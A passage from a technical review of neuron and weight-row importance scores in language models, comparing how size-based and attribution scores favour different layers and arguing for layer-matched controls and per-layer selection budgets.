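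Alignment scores in a module add up to the length of its update. The gap in the middle layers may therefore arise either because the MLPs there write shorter updates or because their neurons contribute more evenly to each update. Wang and colleagues link the overall pattern to earlier evidence that layers at different depths perform different functions.

A score designed to predict false answers gives a similar profile. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, looked for MLP neurons whose activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, differs between questions it will get right and questions it will get wrong. They tested Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 8,000 factual questions for each model, half answered correctly and half falsely. For a neuron with activation a, gate input g (the gate's value before the SiLU function) and output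 vector w, the score is

R = | mean of (a − g) for false answers − mean of (a − g) for correct answers | · ‖w‖

Derogar Odolou and colleagues ranked the neurons of all layers together on three subsets of the data. They kept the neurons that ranked highest across the subsets, choosing as many as there are channels in the residual stream (4,096 in Llama-3-8B). In all three models, most of these neurons lie in the upper layers. The number of selected neurons per layer starts to rise around the middle of the network in Mistral and Llama, while in Qwen they cluster more tightly in the upper layers.

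This score measures the gap between two averages without dividing it by the spread of the values, so it depends on the scale of a layer's activations. Suppose a − g in an early neuron averages 0.2 before false answers and 0.1 before correct ones, with a typical spread of 0.1, while in a late neuron it averages 2 and 1, with a spread of 1. Both neurons separate the two groups of questions equally well, but if their output vectors are equally long, the late one scores ten times higher.

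Weight-based scores also favour late layers. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) scored rows of weight matrices in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 128 short passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and plotted each layer's mean score. These rows are not neurons in the sense used so far. A row of the gate matrix or of the matrix that supplies the values feeds one MLP neuron, but a row of a module's output matrix sets one channel of what the whole module adds to the stream.

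In both models, weight magnitude and Wanda scores rise toward the late layers. Weight magnitude uses no data, so its rise means the weights are larger on average in later layers. Larger inputs therefore can't be the only reason Wanda scores rise. Mean activation is flatter across layers on LLaMA-3.1-8B, so size-based scores don't all follow the trend equally.

Eswar and colleagues adapted Wanda, which scores individual weights, by summing the scores along each row. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the sum has 14,336 terms for each row of the MLP's output matrix and 4,096 for every other row. This gives the longer rows an advantage in a global ranking, but it doesn't produce a depth trend because every layer has the same mix of rows.

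### Attribution scores that favour early and middle layers

Eswar and colleagues scored the same rows with AttnLRP, the variant of relevance propagation described earlier, and with integrated gradients with 16 steps from a zero baseline. Both attribution scores measure contributions to next-token prediction, and both concentrate in the early and middle layers, where weight magnitude and Wanda are lower. Because the models and units are identical, the difference in profile comes from the scores. The choice of text affected the rankings much less. When Eswar and colleagues rescored LLaMA-3.1-8B on C4, a collection of web pages, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.92 for AttnLRP and 0.97 for integrated gradients.

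The cultural neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues identified also lie mainly in shallow to middle MLP layers. They scored each neuron by gradient times activation on 12,701 multiple-choice items about food, work and sport in 16 countries, and subtracted its score on a control version that left out the question but kept the answer choices. They then removed neurons that scored highly on a reading test in which the answer was always a country named in the passage. The remaining "culture-general" neurons make up less than 1% of all neurons in the six models studied, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Phi and Falcon families.

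Several of these steps can affect the profile. The threshold is 1% for MLP neurons and 0.2% for attention neurons, so equal numbers of candidates would yield five MLP neurons for every attention neuron before filtering. The concentration in MLPs is therefore partly a result of the thresholds. Yamamoto and colleagues didn't apply separate thresholds to "culture-specific" neurons, which serve a single culture, yet these also lie mainly in shallow to middle MLPs.

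The scoring rule may also favour early layers because it takes each neuron's maximum over all token positions. An early neuron's output at any position can affect the answer through later attention modules, while a last-layer neuron's output matters only at the positions where the model predicts the answer, so early neurons have more chances to get a high score. The control version may also favour early layers if late neurons that help select an answer letter score about equally with and without the question.

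An older result shows that gradient methods don't always favour early layers. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* used integrated gradients to find the neurons behind factual recall in BERT (2018). According to Yamamoto and colleagues, it found a small number of them, in the deep layers. Because BERT is Post-LN, a steadily lengthening residual stream can't explain this concentration.

### Rank correlations between scores

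To measure how much the scores disagree, Eswar and colleagues computed Spearman correlations over all the rows in each model, about 1.4 million in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The correlation is 1 if two rankings have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Scores compared | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda and mean activation | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
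| Wanda and weight magnitude | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Relevance propagation and integrated gradients | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Relevance propagation and Wanda | −0.43 | −0.06 | −0.37 |
| Integrated gradients and Wanda | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Relevance propagation and mean activation | −0.36 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and mean activation | −0.44 | −0.43 | −0.35 |
| Relevance propagation and weight magnitude | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
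| Integrated gradients and weight magnitude | −0.35 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

The scores fall into two families. Weight magnitude, Wanda and mean activation correlate positively with one another, and so do the two attribution scores. In the Llama models, every correlation between the families is negative. In Qwen3-8B, weight magnitude is practically unrelated to either attribution score, and relevance propagation is nearly unrelated to Wanda. Eswar and colleagues describe the families as ranking rows in opposite order, which is too strong for that model.

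Two scores can order the rows within each layer identically and still correlate negatively over the whole network. For example, suppose an early layer and a late layer have three rows each. One score ranks the early rows 1, 2, 3 and the late rows 4, 5, 6, while the other ranks the same early rows 4, 5, 6 and the late rows 1, 2, 3. The correlation over all six rows is −0.54. Opposite depth profiles alone can therefore produce a value close to the −0.58 between integrated gradients and Wanda.

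Depth probably isn't the whole explanation in the real models. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, mean activation has a fairly flat profile but still correlates at −0.44 with integrated gradients. The negative correlation might come from differences between types of matrix, which the calculation also pools, or from real disagreement about individual rows. Computing correlations separately within each layer and matrix would distinguish the two.

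### Value neurons and query neurons

A score that counts only direct effects on the prediction will tend to select neurons in late layers. Yu and Ananiadou call these neurons "value neurons" because their outputs, when projected onto the vocabulary, raise the probability of the right answer. The query neurons that activate them may not promote the answer themselves.

Yu and Ananiadou added up the direct contributions of each module in Llama-7B for six types of answer, such as languages, countries and numbers. For every type, the ten modules that contributed most are in layers 16 to 31 (the last layer). Whether attention or MLP modules contributed more depends on the type of answer. For names of languages, the attention modules contributed 6.28 units of log-probability in total and the MLPs 1.74. For numbers, the attention modules contributed 2.22 and the MLPs 5.60.

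The exact position of the value neurons depends on how the score measures an increase in probability. Yu and Ananiadou selected the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons for each question. These neurons came from layers 23 to 31 when the score was the increase in probability, and from layers 17 to 31 when it was the increase in log-probability. The model, questions and neuron outputs were the same in both cases.

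To explain the difference, Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps along a straight line from the vector that enters the first layer to the final vector, and decoded the vector at each step. The log-probability of the right answer rose almost linearly over the first 40 steps, whereas the probability rose mainly over the last 20. A write that raises the answer's probability from 0.01% to 1% therefore gets a large log-probability score but a probability score near zero. The real residual stream doesn't follow a straight line, so the step numbers don't correspond to layers.

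Yu and Ananiadou identified query neurons by computing the inner product of each value neuron's input weights with every earlier write. A large product means the write helps activate the value neuron. Attention value neurons depended mainly on MLP neurons in shallow and middle layers, while MLP value neurons depended mainly on attention modules in middle to deep layers. Some of these attention modules also contributed directly to the answer.

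In both Llama-7B and GPT2-large, the number of MLP neurons that rank among the top 1,000 query neurons but not the top 1,000 value neurons starts to fall at about 60% of the network's depth. Part of this decline follows from the definition, because a query neuron must come before the value neuron it activates, so neurons in the last layers have few or no possible targets. The count also excludes neurons that rank in both groups, which removes more late neurons.

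The shallow query neurons still have a large effect on the answer. In Llama-7B, setting 1,000 of them to zero for each question reduced the probability of the right answer by about 95% on average, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons.

Gradient scores can include a query neuron's effect through later value neurons, while logit projection measures only the neuron's direct contribution to the logits. Some of the difference between early and late profiles may therefore arise because the methods measure different effects, and both profiles could be correct.

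Averaging over many examples may also shift a profile toward late layers. Yu and Ananiadou found that in Llama-7B, 14.1% of value neurons but only 5.2% of query neurons ranked in the top 300 for more than half of the questions about one type of answer. A dataset average gives higher scores to neurons that matter for many questions, so it could rank an early neuron low even if that neuron was essential for a few.

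### The effect of the target behaviour

Eswar and colleagues also scored weight rows for their role in refusing harmful requests, using the instruction-tuned versions of their models. For each prompt, they compared the logits of tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", with those of tokens that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They computed how strongly each row pushed toward compliance and converted this into a percentile rank within its layer. A row's final score is its rank on harmful prompts minus its rank on matched harmless ones.

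For prompts about hate, one study divided the layers into thirds and located the 1% of rows with the largest rank differences in either direction. An even spread would put about 33% in each third. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, 44% of the rows selected by relevance propagation were in the late third, while 40% of those selected by integrated gradients were in the early third. In Qwen3-8B, both methods favored early layers, with 59% of the relevance propagation rows in the early third.

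For relevance propagation on LLaMA-3.1-8B, this reverses the early-to-middle profile found for next-token prediction. The different target behaviour could explain the reversal, but the two measurements also differ in prompts, model version and use of percentile ranks. Cleaner comparisons within the refusal experiment show that the profile can differ between two attribution methods on one model and between two models under one method.

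Percentile ranks run from 0 to 1 in every layer, so these profiles can't arise simply because one layer's scores are all larger than another's. An uneven profile may still have causes other than the location of refusal. If a layer's scores are very close together, small random changes can move a row through many percentiles.

Counts by module type also need a baseline. Refusal only slightly favours the two matrices that feed MLP neurons in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, these matrices contain 77.6% of the top 1% of rows under relevance propagation, which is why Eswar and colleagues describe refusal as concentrated in the MLPs. But these matrices also hold 28,672 of the 43,008 rows in each layer, so a random selection would take about 66.7% of its rows from them. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures are 69.4% and 63.2%.

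### Scale or function

Scores based on the size of weights, activations or writes favour late layers most consistently. They do so in six models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, on code, mathematics, factual questions and encyclopedia text, although mean activation on LLaMA-3.1-8B is a partial exception. The six models have only 4 to 8 billion parameters and similar designs, so the trend may not hold for much larger models or other architectures. Scores based on direct contribution to the logits also favour late layers in Llama-7B and GPT2-large.

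Gradient and relevance scores vary less regularly with depth, and the highest are not always in early layers. High-scoring neurons are concentrated in early and middle layers for next-token prediction and cultural questions, but in deep layers for facts in BERT. For refusal, their location depends on the model and the method.

None of these profiles can show whether scores differ between layers because of scale or because of function. Late neurons will take most of the top places in a global ranking if late layers produce larger scores regardless of importance, or if they contain most of the neurons that matter for a task. Both may be true of the same network.

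Derogar Odolou and colleagues provide some evidence that the layers with the most high-scoring neurons need not hold the most useful information. They ranked neurons across all layers and also across only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of layers. They then trained linear classifiers on the activity of the selected neurons to detect false answers in two other question sets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In five of the six combinations of model and question set, the best classifier used neurons from only the first 50% or 75% of layers, although most of the highest-scoring neurons were in the upper layers.

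The late neurons could still carry relevant information. The residual stream keeps the output of earlier layers available, so late neurons may respond to information the model already computed in its middle layers. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest this overlap because adding late layers brought little improvement. Their experiments measured only how well the neurons predict false answers and didn't alter any neurons, so the results don't show which ones cause the errors.

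## What a single global ranking selects, and how to test whether it is right

A small invented network illustrates the harm a global ranking can do when late layers have inflated scores. The network has three layers of four neurons, and the effect of removing several neurons is the sum of their individual effects. The importance score orders the neurons correctly within each layer, but multiplies their true effects by 1 in the first layer, 2 in the second and 8 in the third.

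| Layer | True effects | Multiplier | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1, 1 | 1 | 5, 3, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 2 | 8, 4, 2, 2 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 8 | 24, 16, 16, 8 |

The three highest scores, 24, 16 and 16, all belong to layer 3, and those neurons have a total effect of 7. The best possible choice of three neurons has effects of 5, 4 and 3, a total of 12. The most important neuron in the network ranks below every neuron in layer 3, including one with an effect of 1.

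The ranking is also wrong at the bottom. Deleting the seven lowest-scoring neurons removes all of layer 1 and three neurons from layer 2, with a total effect of 14, whereas the seven least important neurons have a total effect of 9.

The same twelve scores could also be correct, with no inflation. The neurons in layer 3 would then have effects of 24, 16, 16 and 8, and the global top three would be the best choice, with a total effect of 56, compared with 37 for the top neuron from each layer. The scores are identical in both cases, so only an intervention on the network can show which case holds.

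### Why the extreme top magnifies differences in scale

Even a multiplier much smaller than 8 can largely determine which neurons are selected when the selection takes only the very highest scores. Suppose an early and a late layer have the same number of neurons, and the scores in each are normally distributed with mean zero. The standard deviation is 1 in the early layer and 1.5 in the late one.

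| Cutoff score | Share of early layer above it | Share of late layer above it | Late neurons per early neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 4.5 | 0.0003% | 0.13% | about 400 |

The scale difference is 50% in every row, but the imbalance grows as the cutoff rises because the tail of a normal distribution falls ever more steeply. A score of 4.5 is three standard deviations from the centre in the late layer but four and a half in the early one. A cutoff of 3 selects about 1.2% of all the neurons in this example, which is already more than many neuron studies select.

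The shape of the score distribution's tail matters as much as its scale. If the share of neurons above a cutoff t fell in proportion to 1/t³, the late layer would supply 3.4 times as many neurons as the early one at every high cutoff, so a stricter cutoff would not worsen the imbalance.

### Layer collapse in pruning

One cutoff emptied the first layer of the invented network, and the same thing happens in real pruning. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) describes layer collapse in image classifiers pruned before training. In layer collapse, an algorithm deletes every weight in one layer while other layers still have weights it could remove instead. No signal can then pass through the empty layer, so the network cannot learn.

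Layer collapse, where pruning removes every weight in a layer, often occurs long before it has to. A network with 10 million weights in 10 layers could in principle shrink by a factor of a million and still have one weight in each layer. The methods that Tanaka and colleagues examined emptied a layer well before this limit, and accuracy then dropped suddenly. Random pruning first emptied the layer with the fewest weights. Pruning by weight magnitude first emptied the widest layers, because standard initialisation gives wide layers smaller weights. Two gradient-based scores, SNIP and GraSP, first emptied the layer with the most weights.

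A conservation law explains the behaviour of the gradient scores. Let R be a number that depends on the network's output, such as the loss. The score of a weight w is its value times its gradient:

S(w) = w · ∂R/∂w

This is the counterpart for weights of gradient times activation. Now take a neuron j that receives the input zⱼ and passes on φ(zⱼ), where φ is its activation function. Its input is the sum of its incoming weights times the activations they carry, so the scores of those weights add up to

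Σₖ S(wⱼₖ) = zⱼ · ∂R/∂zⱼ

Each outgoing weight multiplies φ(zⱼ), so the outgoing scores add up to

Σᵢ S(wᵢⱼ) = φ(zⱼ) · ∂R/∂φ(zⱼ)

For ReLU, the two sums are equal, so the total score entering a neuron equals the total leaving it. If zⱼ is positive, φ(zⱼ) equals zⱼ and the two gradients are the same. If zⱼ is negative, both sums are zero.

The weights leaving one layer are the weights entering the next, so every layer of a simple fully connected network has the same total score C, ignoring biases, which account for part of the total. If a layer has N weights, their average score is C/N.

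Suppose one layer has 1,000 weights, another has 100,000, and the scores in each layer sum to C = 1. The average score is 0.001 in the small layer and 0.00001 in the large one, because the same total is spread over 100 times as many weights. If the scores within each layer are nearly equal, a global ranking that keeps the best 1,000 weights keeps the whole small layer and deletes the large one.

Tanaka and colleagues found that in VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, a layer's average SNIP and GraSP scores were inversely related to its size, although the law does not hold exactly for either score. The relationship also held in a version with batch normalisation, where the law itself fails.

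### How recomputing the scores prevents collapse

The conservation law also suggests a remedy that keeps the global ranking. If an algorithm deletes weights in small steps and recomputes the scores after each one, the scores of a layer's remaining weights again add up to the full total. When the large layer in the example shrinks from 100,000 weights to 10,000, its average score rises tenfold relative to the small layer's. If a layer has only one weight left, that weight's score equals the full total, so no other weight can outrank it.

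Tanaka and colleagues proved that pruning cannot empty a layer under three conditions: all scores are positive, every layer's scores add up to the same total, and each step deletes weights whose scores add up to less than that total. Emptying a layer would require deleting its whole total in one step, so collapse cannot happen while a smaller step is possible.

Their algorithm, SynFlow, meets the first two conditions without using any data. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in a vector of ones and adds up the outputs to get R. Each weight's score is the part of R that flows through it. SynFlow prunes in 100 rounds and keeps the same fraction of the remaining weights each time, about 93% if the network is to shrink a thousandfold.

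In 12 combinations of image classifier and dataset, SynFlow gave higher accuracy than random, magnitude, SNIP and GraSP pruning once the network was compressed more than about 32-fold. At milder compression, SNIP and GraSP were sometimes better. Repeating SNIP over several rounds delayed collapse but did not prevent it.

Several parts of this argument do not apply to neuron rankings in language models. The shift comes from differences in layer size, but most language models have layers of equal size. Their usual activation functions also break the equality that holds for ReLU, and because the residual stream bypasses each module, totals can differ between modules, as they can for conductance. The precedent still shows that a soundly derived score can give a layer low values for a reason unrelated to how the network depends on that layer.

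### When an uneven selection is right

Tanaka and colleagues still preferred global ranking to ranking within layers. They cite earlier evidence that global pruning works far better, partly because it can remove different shares from different layers without anyone setting each share by hand. They aimed to improve the scores that determine those shares.

In a follow-up study described by Tanaka and colleagues, Jonathan Frankle and others shuffled SynFlow's choices within each layer, so that every layer kept the same number of weights but at random positions. Accuracy barely changed in convolutional networks at moderate compression, which suggests that SynFlow's advantage there came mostly from how many weights it kept in each layer. Unpublished results suggested that shuffling had a larger effect in fully connected networks.

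Layers in language models may also differ in how much they matter. In the 32-layer model that Muhtar and colleagues trained, for example, nearly half the layers were close to linear. If some layers contribute little, selecting equally from every layer would include unimportant neurons in place of more important ones.

### A causal test of global rankings

Eswar and colleagues tested global rankings on five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They put the weight rows of all attention and MLP matrices, from every layer, into one list. They set either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked share of rows to zero, without retraining, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that always gave equal probability to 10 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 10.

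If a ranking is good, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little damage to the model, and removing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot. The table gives results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 when intact. The table's last column shows average accuracy on eight language tasks, which is 67.1% for the intact model. The consensus ranking averages each row's positions in the relevance propagation and integrated gradients rankings.

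| Ranking | Perplexity without lowest 5% | Perplexity without lowest 30% | Perplexity without highest 30% | Accuracy without lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 12.6 | 66.1 | 1.54 million | 58.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.3 | 97.8 | 1.40 million | 58.4% |
| Relevance propagation | 71.3 | 830 | 8.32 million | 32.5% |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 27.7% |
| Wanda | about 77,800 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 27.8% |
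| Weight magnitude | about 91,800 | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 30.1% |
| Random | 5,647 | 762,286 | 645,432 | 31.3% |

Integrated gradients and the consensus clearly identify rows that the model can lose, even though both use one list for the whole network. A global ranking can therefore work when its scores are good enough. The case for relevance propagation is weaker, because although its perplexity of 830 is far below the random result, the model had already lost most of its accuracy after losing only 10% of its rows. Models with very high perplexities are all broken, so the differences between their perplexities are little evidence of usefulness.

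The size-based rankings can fail even when few rows are removed. Removing Wanda's lowest 5% of rows did far more damage than removing 5% at random. Since Wanda scores rise toward the late layers in this model, its lowest rows probably include many from early layers that the model needs. Differences between matrix types could also contribute, and Eswar and colleagues did not control for depth when testing this ranking. The failure did not occur on Gemma-3-12B, where removing the lowest 10% by Wanda or mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0.

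Repeating the scoring on more data would not have revealed the depth bias, because a bias that comes from the model's weights will appear on any sample of text. When Eswar and colleagues computed scores on LLaMA-3.1-8B from 8 texts and again from 128, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.9998 for Wanda, 0.994 for mean activation, 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for relevance propagation.

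### Layer-matched controls

Integrated gradients could succeed because it finds the right rows, or because most of the rows it removes come from layers that tolerate damage. To distinguish these explanations, Eswar and colleagues used layer-matched controls, which remove the same number of rows from each layer as the ranking does but choose them at random.

| Rows removed (30%) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
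|---|---|---|
| Lowest by integrated gradients | 97.8 | 229 |
| Random, same layer counts | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Lowest by relevance propagation | 830 | 724 |
| Random, same layer counts | 459 | 649 |
| Random from the whole network | 762,286 | 7.19 million |

The choice of rows within layers matters for integrated gradients, because deleting random rows from the same layers gave a perplexity 13 to 14 times higher in both models than deleting the rows it ranked lowest. For relevance propagation, deleting random rows did slightly less damage than deleting the lowest-ranked ones. Its ranking within layers therefore added nothing at this level of removal, and its whole advantage over random deletion came from how it divided the removals among layers.

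Eswar and colleagues correctly conclude that depth allocation alone does not explain the success of the consensus ranking, since neither control came close to its perplexity of 66.1. But the controls also show that allocation has a large effect. Average loss, the logarithm of perplexity, is 13.5 for random deletion on LLaMA-3.1-8B, 7.2 for the integrated gradients control and 4.6 for integrated gradients itself. The layer counts therefore account for about 70% of integrated gradients' improvement over random deletion.

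Random deletion from the whole network removes close to 30% of every layer, so it approximates giving each layer an equal budget and choosing at random what to delete within it. Both unequal allocations did far less damage. This is good evidence that some parts of these models tolerate more deletion than others, though depth may not be the only reason. Elsewhere in the study, "layer" means a single weight matrix, and LLaMA-3.1-8B has 224 of them. If the controls used that definition, they also preserved how deletions were divided among the types of matrix, and some of the benefit may come from sparing the more sensitive types.

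### Testing rows for a specific behaviour

Low perplexity after deletion shows that a ranking can identify dispensable rows, but not that the rows responsible for a particular behaviour are at the top of the list. Eswar and colleagues tested this by trying to make instruction-tuned models refuse harmful requests more often. They deleted the rows that most favoured compliance with harmful prompts, using the harmful-minus-harmless scores described earlier with a penalty for rows important to general language.

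The unedited LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 48.8% of harmful prompts about hate. After the researchers deleted the 2% of rows ranked highest by relevance propagation, it refused 81.4%. Deleting random rows from the same layers instead lowered the refusal rate, which averaged 27.4% across three layer-matched controls and was 38.6% in the highest.

| Type of harmful prompt | Rows deleted | Refusals with chosen rows | Average refusals with layer-matched controls |
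|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The results for hate and crime are strong evidence that the choice of rows within layers matters. The comparison somewhat favours the chosen rows, because Eswar and colleagues picked the best of 36 settings for each type of prompt. But neighbouring settings usually came within 10 to 20 percentage points, so this search can't explain a 54-point gap.

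The medical and legal gaps are harder to interpret because the control rows were drawn at random from each layer, without the penalty that protected rows important to language. In the base version of the model, deleting 10% of rows at random raised perplexity from 10.6 to about 40,100. A model this badly damaged may produce text that no classifier would label a refusal. The real edits also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 51% to zero. A fairer control would use random rows that matched the chosen ones in general importance as well as in layer.

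### What a layer-matched control leaves open

A layer-matched control draws the same number of random neurons from each layer as the selection being tested, so it can't show whether a different allocation across layers would work better. In the invented network, the global ranking selects three neurons from layer 3 with a total effect of 7. Three random neurons from that layer have an average total of 6, and three from the whole network average 6.5. The selection beats both controls, but a different allocation would give a total of 12.

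Every global selection can be split into two decisions: how many neurons to take from each layer, and which ones. A full test would vary both. The results for integrated gradients on LLaMA-3.1-8B fill three of the four places in such a design:

| Number of rows removed per layer | Rows chosen by score | Rows chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the global ranking | 97.8 | 1,301 |
| Roughly equal share of each layer | Not reported | 762,286 |

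Comparing a global ranking with ranking inside each layer requires the missing result, which is the perplexity after removing the lowest 30% of each layer by integrated gradients. If it were below 97.8, equal budgets would be better for this task. The large gap in the right-hand column suggests they would be worse, but choosing rows well might matter more when some of them must come from sensitive layers.

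Based on how their scores are distributed across layers, Wang and colleagues predict that late neurons would dominate a global list. Their main suppression experiments give every method the same budget in each layer and module, so these experiments compare scores but also do not test a global selection against a stratified one.

Another control gives weak evidence that the allocation from relevance propagation could be improved. Eswar and colleagues randomly shuffled the integrated gradients ranks and averaged them with the unshuffled relevance propagation ranks. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, this reduced perplexity from 830 to 119, although the shuffled ranks contained no information. The noise probably spread the deletions over more layers, but it also changed which rows were deleted within each layer, so the result does not isolate the effect of allocation.

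These tests can't show that the selected rows are necessary or unique, and Eswar and colleagues don't claim that they do. For refusal, the top 1% of rows ranked by relevance propagation and the top 1% ranked by integrated gradients had a Jaccard similarity of only 3% to 6%, yet deleting either set increased refusals. A selection can therefore pass a causal test even if other neurons, or other layers, can produce the same effect.

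### How depth affects ablation itself

Ablation can check importance scores, but its results also depend on depth. Removing an early neuron can have a large effect even if its own write is small, because that write passes through every later module.

Eswar and colleagues use this mechanism to explain a side effect in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where integrated gradients selected more early rows for refusal than relevance propagation did. They argue that changes to early rows grow as they pass through later layers, which increases refusals but also affects harmless prompts. For adult content, every integrated gradients setting that substantially increased refusals of harmful requests also made the model refuse at least 18% of harmless ones. With relevance propagation at the chosen setting, the model refused 0.8% of harmless requests.

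Later layers can also reduce the measured effect of an ablation by partly making up for what was removed. Wang and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023) for this downstream compensation. Suppose an early neuron contributes 5 to a logit, and later modules add 4 when it is removed. Its measured effect is 1. A neuron in the last module that contributes 3 has no later module to compensate for it, so its measured effect is 3. Both measurements are correct for the removal of each neuron, but they rank the two neurons in the opposite order from their contributions in the intact model.

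Propagation can make early neurons look more important, and compensation can make them look less so. The balance may vary between models and behaviours, so no fixed correction for depth will work everywhere.

Eswar and colleagues measure the difference in perplexity between removing the highest-ranked rows and removing the lowest-ranked rows. They argue that the general shock of deletion cancels because both sets are the same size. But the two sets usually come from different layers, so subtraction leaves any shock that depends on depth. Comparing neurons within the same module avoids much of this problem, because their writes enter the residual stream at the same point and pass through the same later layers.

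## How fixed per-layer budgets work

Under a per-layer budget, the scores decide only which neurons fill a layer's places, not how many places it has.

### The procedure

Stratified selection needs one importance score per neuron and runs in five steps:

1. Put the neurons into groups, one for each combination of layer and module. A 36-layer model has 36 attention groups and 36 MLP groups.
2. Set a budget for each group, either a count K or a fraction of the group's neurons.
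3. Rank the neurons in each group by score.
4. Take neurons from the top of each ranking until the group's budget is full.
5. Pool the selections from all groups.

The word "stratified" comes from survey statistics. A statistician divides a population into non-overlapping groups called strata, such as regions or age bands, and samples each one separately so that none is left out by chance. In a neural network, the strata are the modules in its layers. Statisticians usually sample at random within each stratum because they want to estimate an average for the whole population. Researchers studying neurons take the highest scorers instead, so their selections cover every layer but don't represent each layer's typical neuron.

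### Why unknown layer scales drop out

Suppose the scores in each group g pass through a strictly increasing function f_g, meaning that a larger input always gives a larger output. The function can differ from group to group. For any two neurons i and j in the same group,

sᵢ > sⱼ exactly when f_g(sᵢ) > f_g(sⱼ)

The order within each group therefore stays the same, and so do its top K neurons. Equal scores also stay equal, so a fixed tie-breaking rule still picks the same neurons. Pooling involves no comparison between groups, so the whole selection is unchanged.

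Multiplying every score in a layer by the same positive constant does not change their order. If the scores in layer l equal the true effects times an unknown positive constant cₗ, a researcher can therefore still select the right neurons within that layer. The same holds if an unknown constant is added to every score in the layer. A global ranking is guaranteed to select the right neurons only if the same strictly increasing function relates true effects to scores in every layer.

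In the invented three-layer network, where late scores were inflated up to eightfold, a budget of one neuron per layer selects the neurons with scores 5, 8 and 24. Their true effects are 5, 4 and 3, which total 12, the highest possible for three neurons. The top three on the global list total only 7. Raising the third layer's multiplier from 8 to 8,000 would not change the per-layer selection. Budgets also help when choosing neurons to delete. Deleting the two lowest scorers in each layer removes a total effect of 7, the minimum for six neurons, while deleting the six lowest scorers on the global list removes 9. Layer collapse is also impossible if each layer's deletion budget is smaller than the layer.

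The total of 12 is optimal only because the three layers have similar true effects. When the same scores were correct, one neuron per layer gave 37 out of a possible 56. Equal budgets ignore all differences in score between layers, whether they come from scale or from function. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) instead ranks the units of all layers together under the same total budget. It does this for transcoders, which are trained to stand in for MLPs and have few active units.

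The guarantee covers functions of the finished score, but a layer's scale can also affect how the score is computed. RACE's final score, CAM, contains a constant from its prior that does not grow with the layer's scale. For example, suppose two neurons in one layer have 100 observations each. Neuron A's alignment averages 0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and neuron B's is always 0.048. Their CAM scores are about 0.0250 and 0.0244, so A ranks first. If every write in the layer becomes ten times longer, the scores are about 0.41 and 0.45, and B ranks first. At the smaller scale, the constant makes most of the difference in stability disappear from the scores. With 98,560 observations, the number in RACE's run on Python tasks, A ranks first at both scales.

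CAM also replaces negative values with zero, which is not a strictly increasing function because it turns different negative values into ties. If a layer had fewer than K positive scores, its remaining places would have to be filled arbitrarily. This seems unlikely at the budgets in use, since even with ten scoring prompts, Wang and colleagues found positive CAM scores for 81.75% of neurons at the default confidence level.

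### Fixed counts and fixed percentages

Most language models have the same number of neurons in every layer of a given module type, so within that type a fixed count and a fixed percentage are equivalent budgets. They differ when a study compares attention with MLPs, or one model with another. The table uses the three models on which Wang and colleagues tested RACE.

| Model and module | Neurons per layer | Five neurons as a share | 1% as a count |
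|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, attention | 4,096 | 0.12% | 41 |
| Qwen3-4B, MLP | 9,728 | 0.05% | 97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention | 4,096 | 0.12% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | 14,336 | 0.03% | 143 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, attention | 5,120 | 0.10% | 51 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, MLP | 27,648 | 0.02% | 276 |

(For Qwen3-4B, Wang and colleagues list 2,560 attention neurons per layer, but their total of 497,664 neurons in 36 layers implies 4,096.)

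In OLMo-3.1-32B, removing five neurons per layer from each module takes out 5.4 times as large a share of the attention neurons as of the MLP neurons. Removing 1% from each equalises the shares but takes out 5.4 times as many MLP neurons as attention neurons. Under either budget, if one module appears more important, the budget rule may be part of the reason. Reporting both the count and the percentage shows readers which one the study held equal.

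An equal per-layer budget must also select at least one neuron from every layer, which means at least 36 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, so this method cannot isolate the ten most important neurons in the network.

### Why RACE stratifies, and how its filter works

Wang and colleagues stratify partly because CAM scores rise with depth, so they expect late neurons to dominate a global list. They also want the selection to cover every stage of the model's computation, and they cite research on what different layers do, including findings that BERT's early layers capture phrases and surface features, its middle layers syntax, and its late layers meaning.

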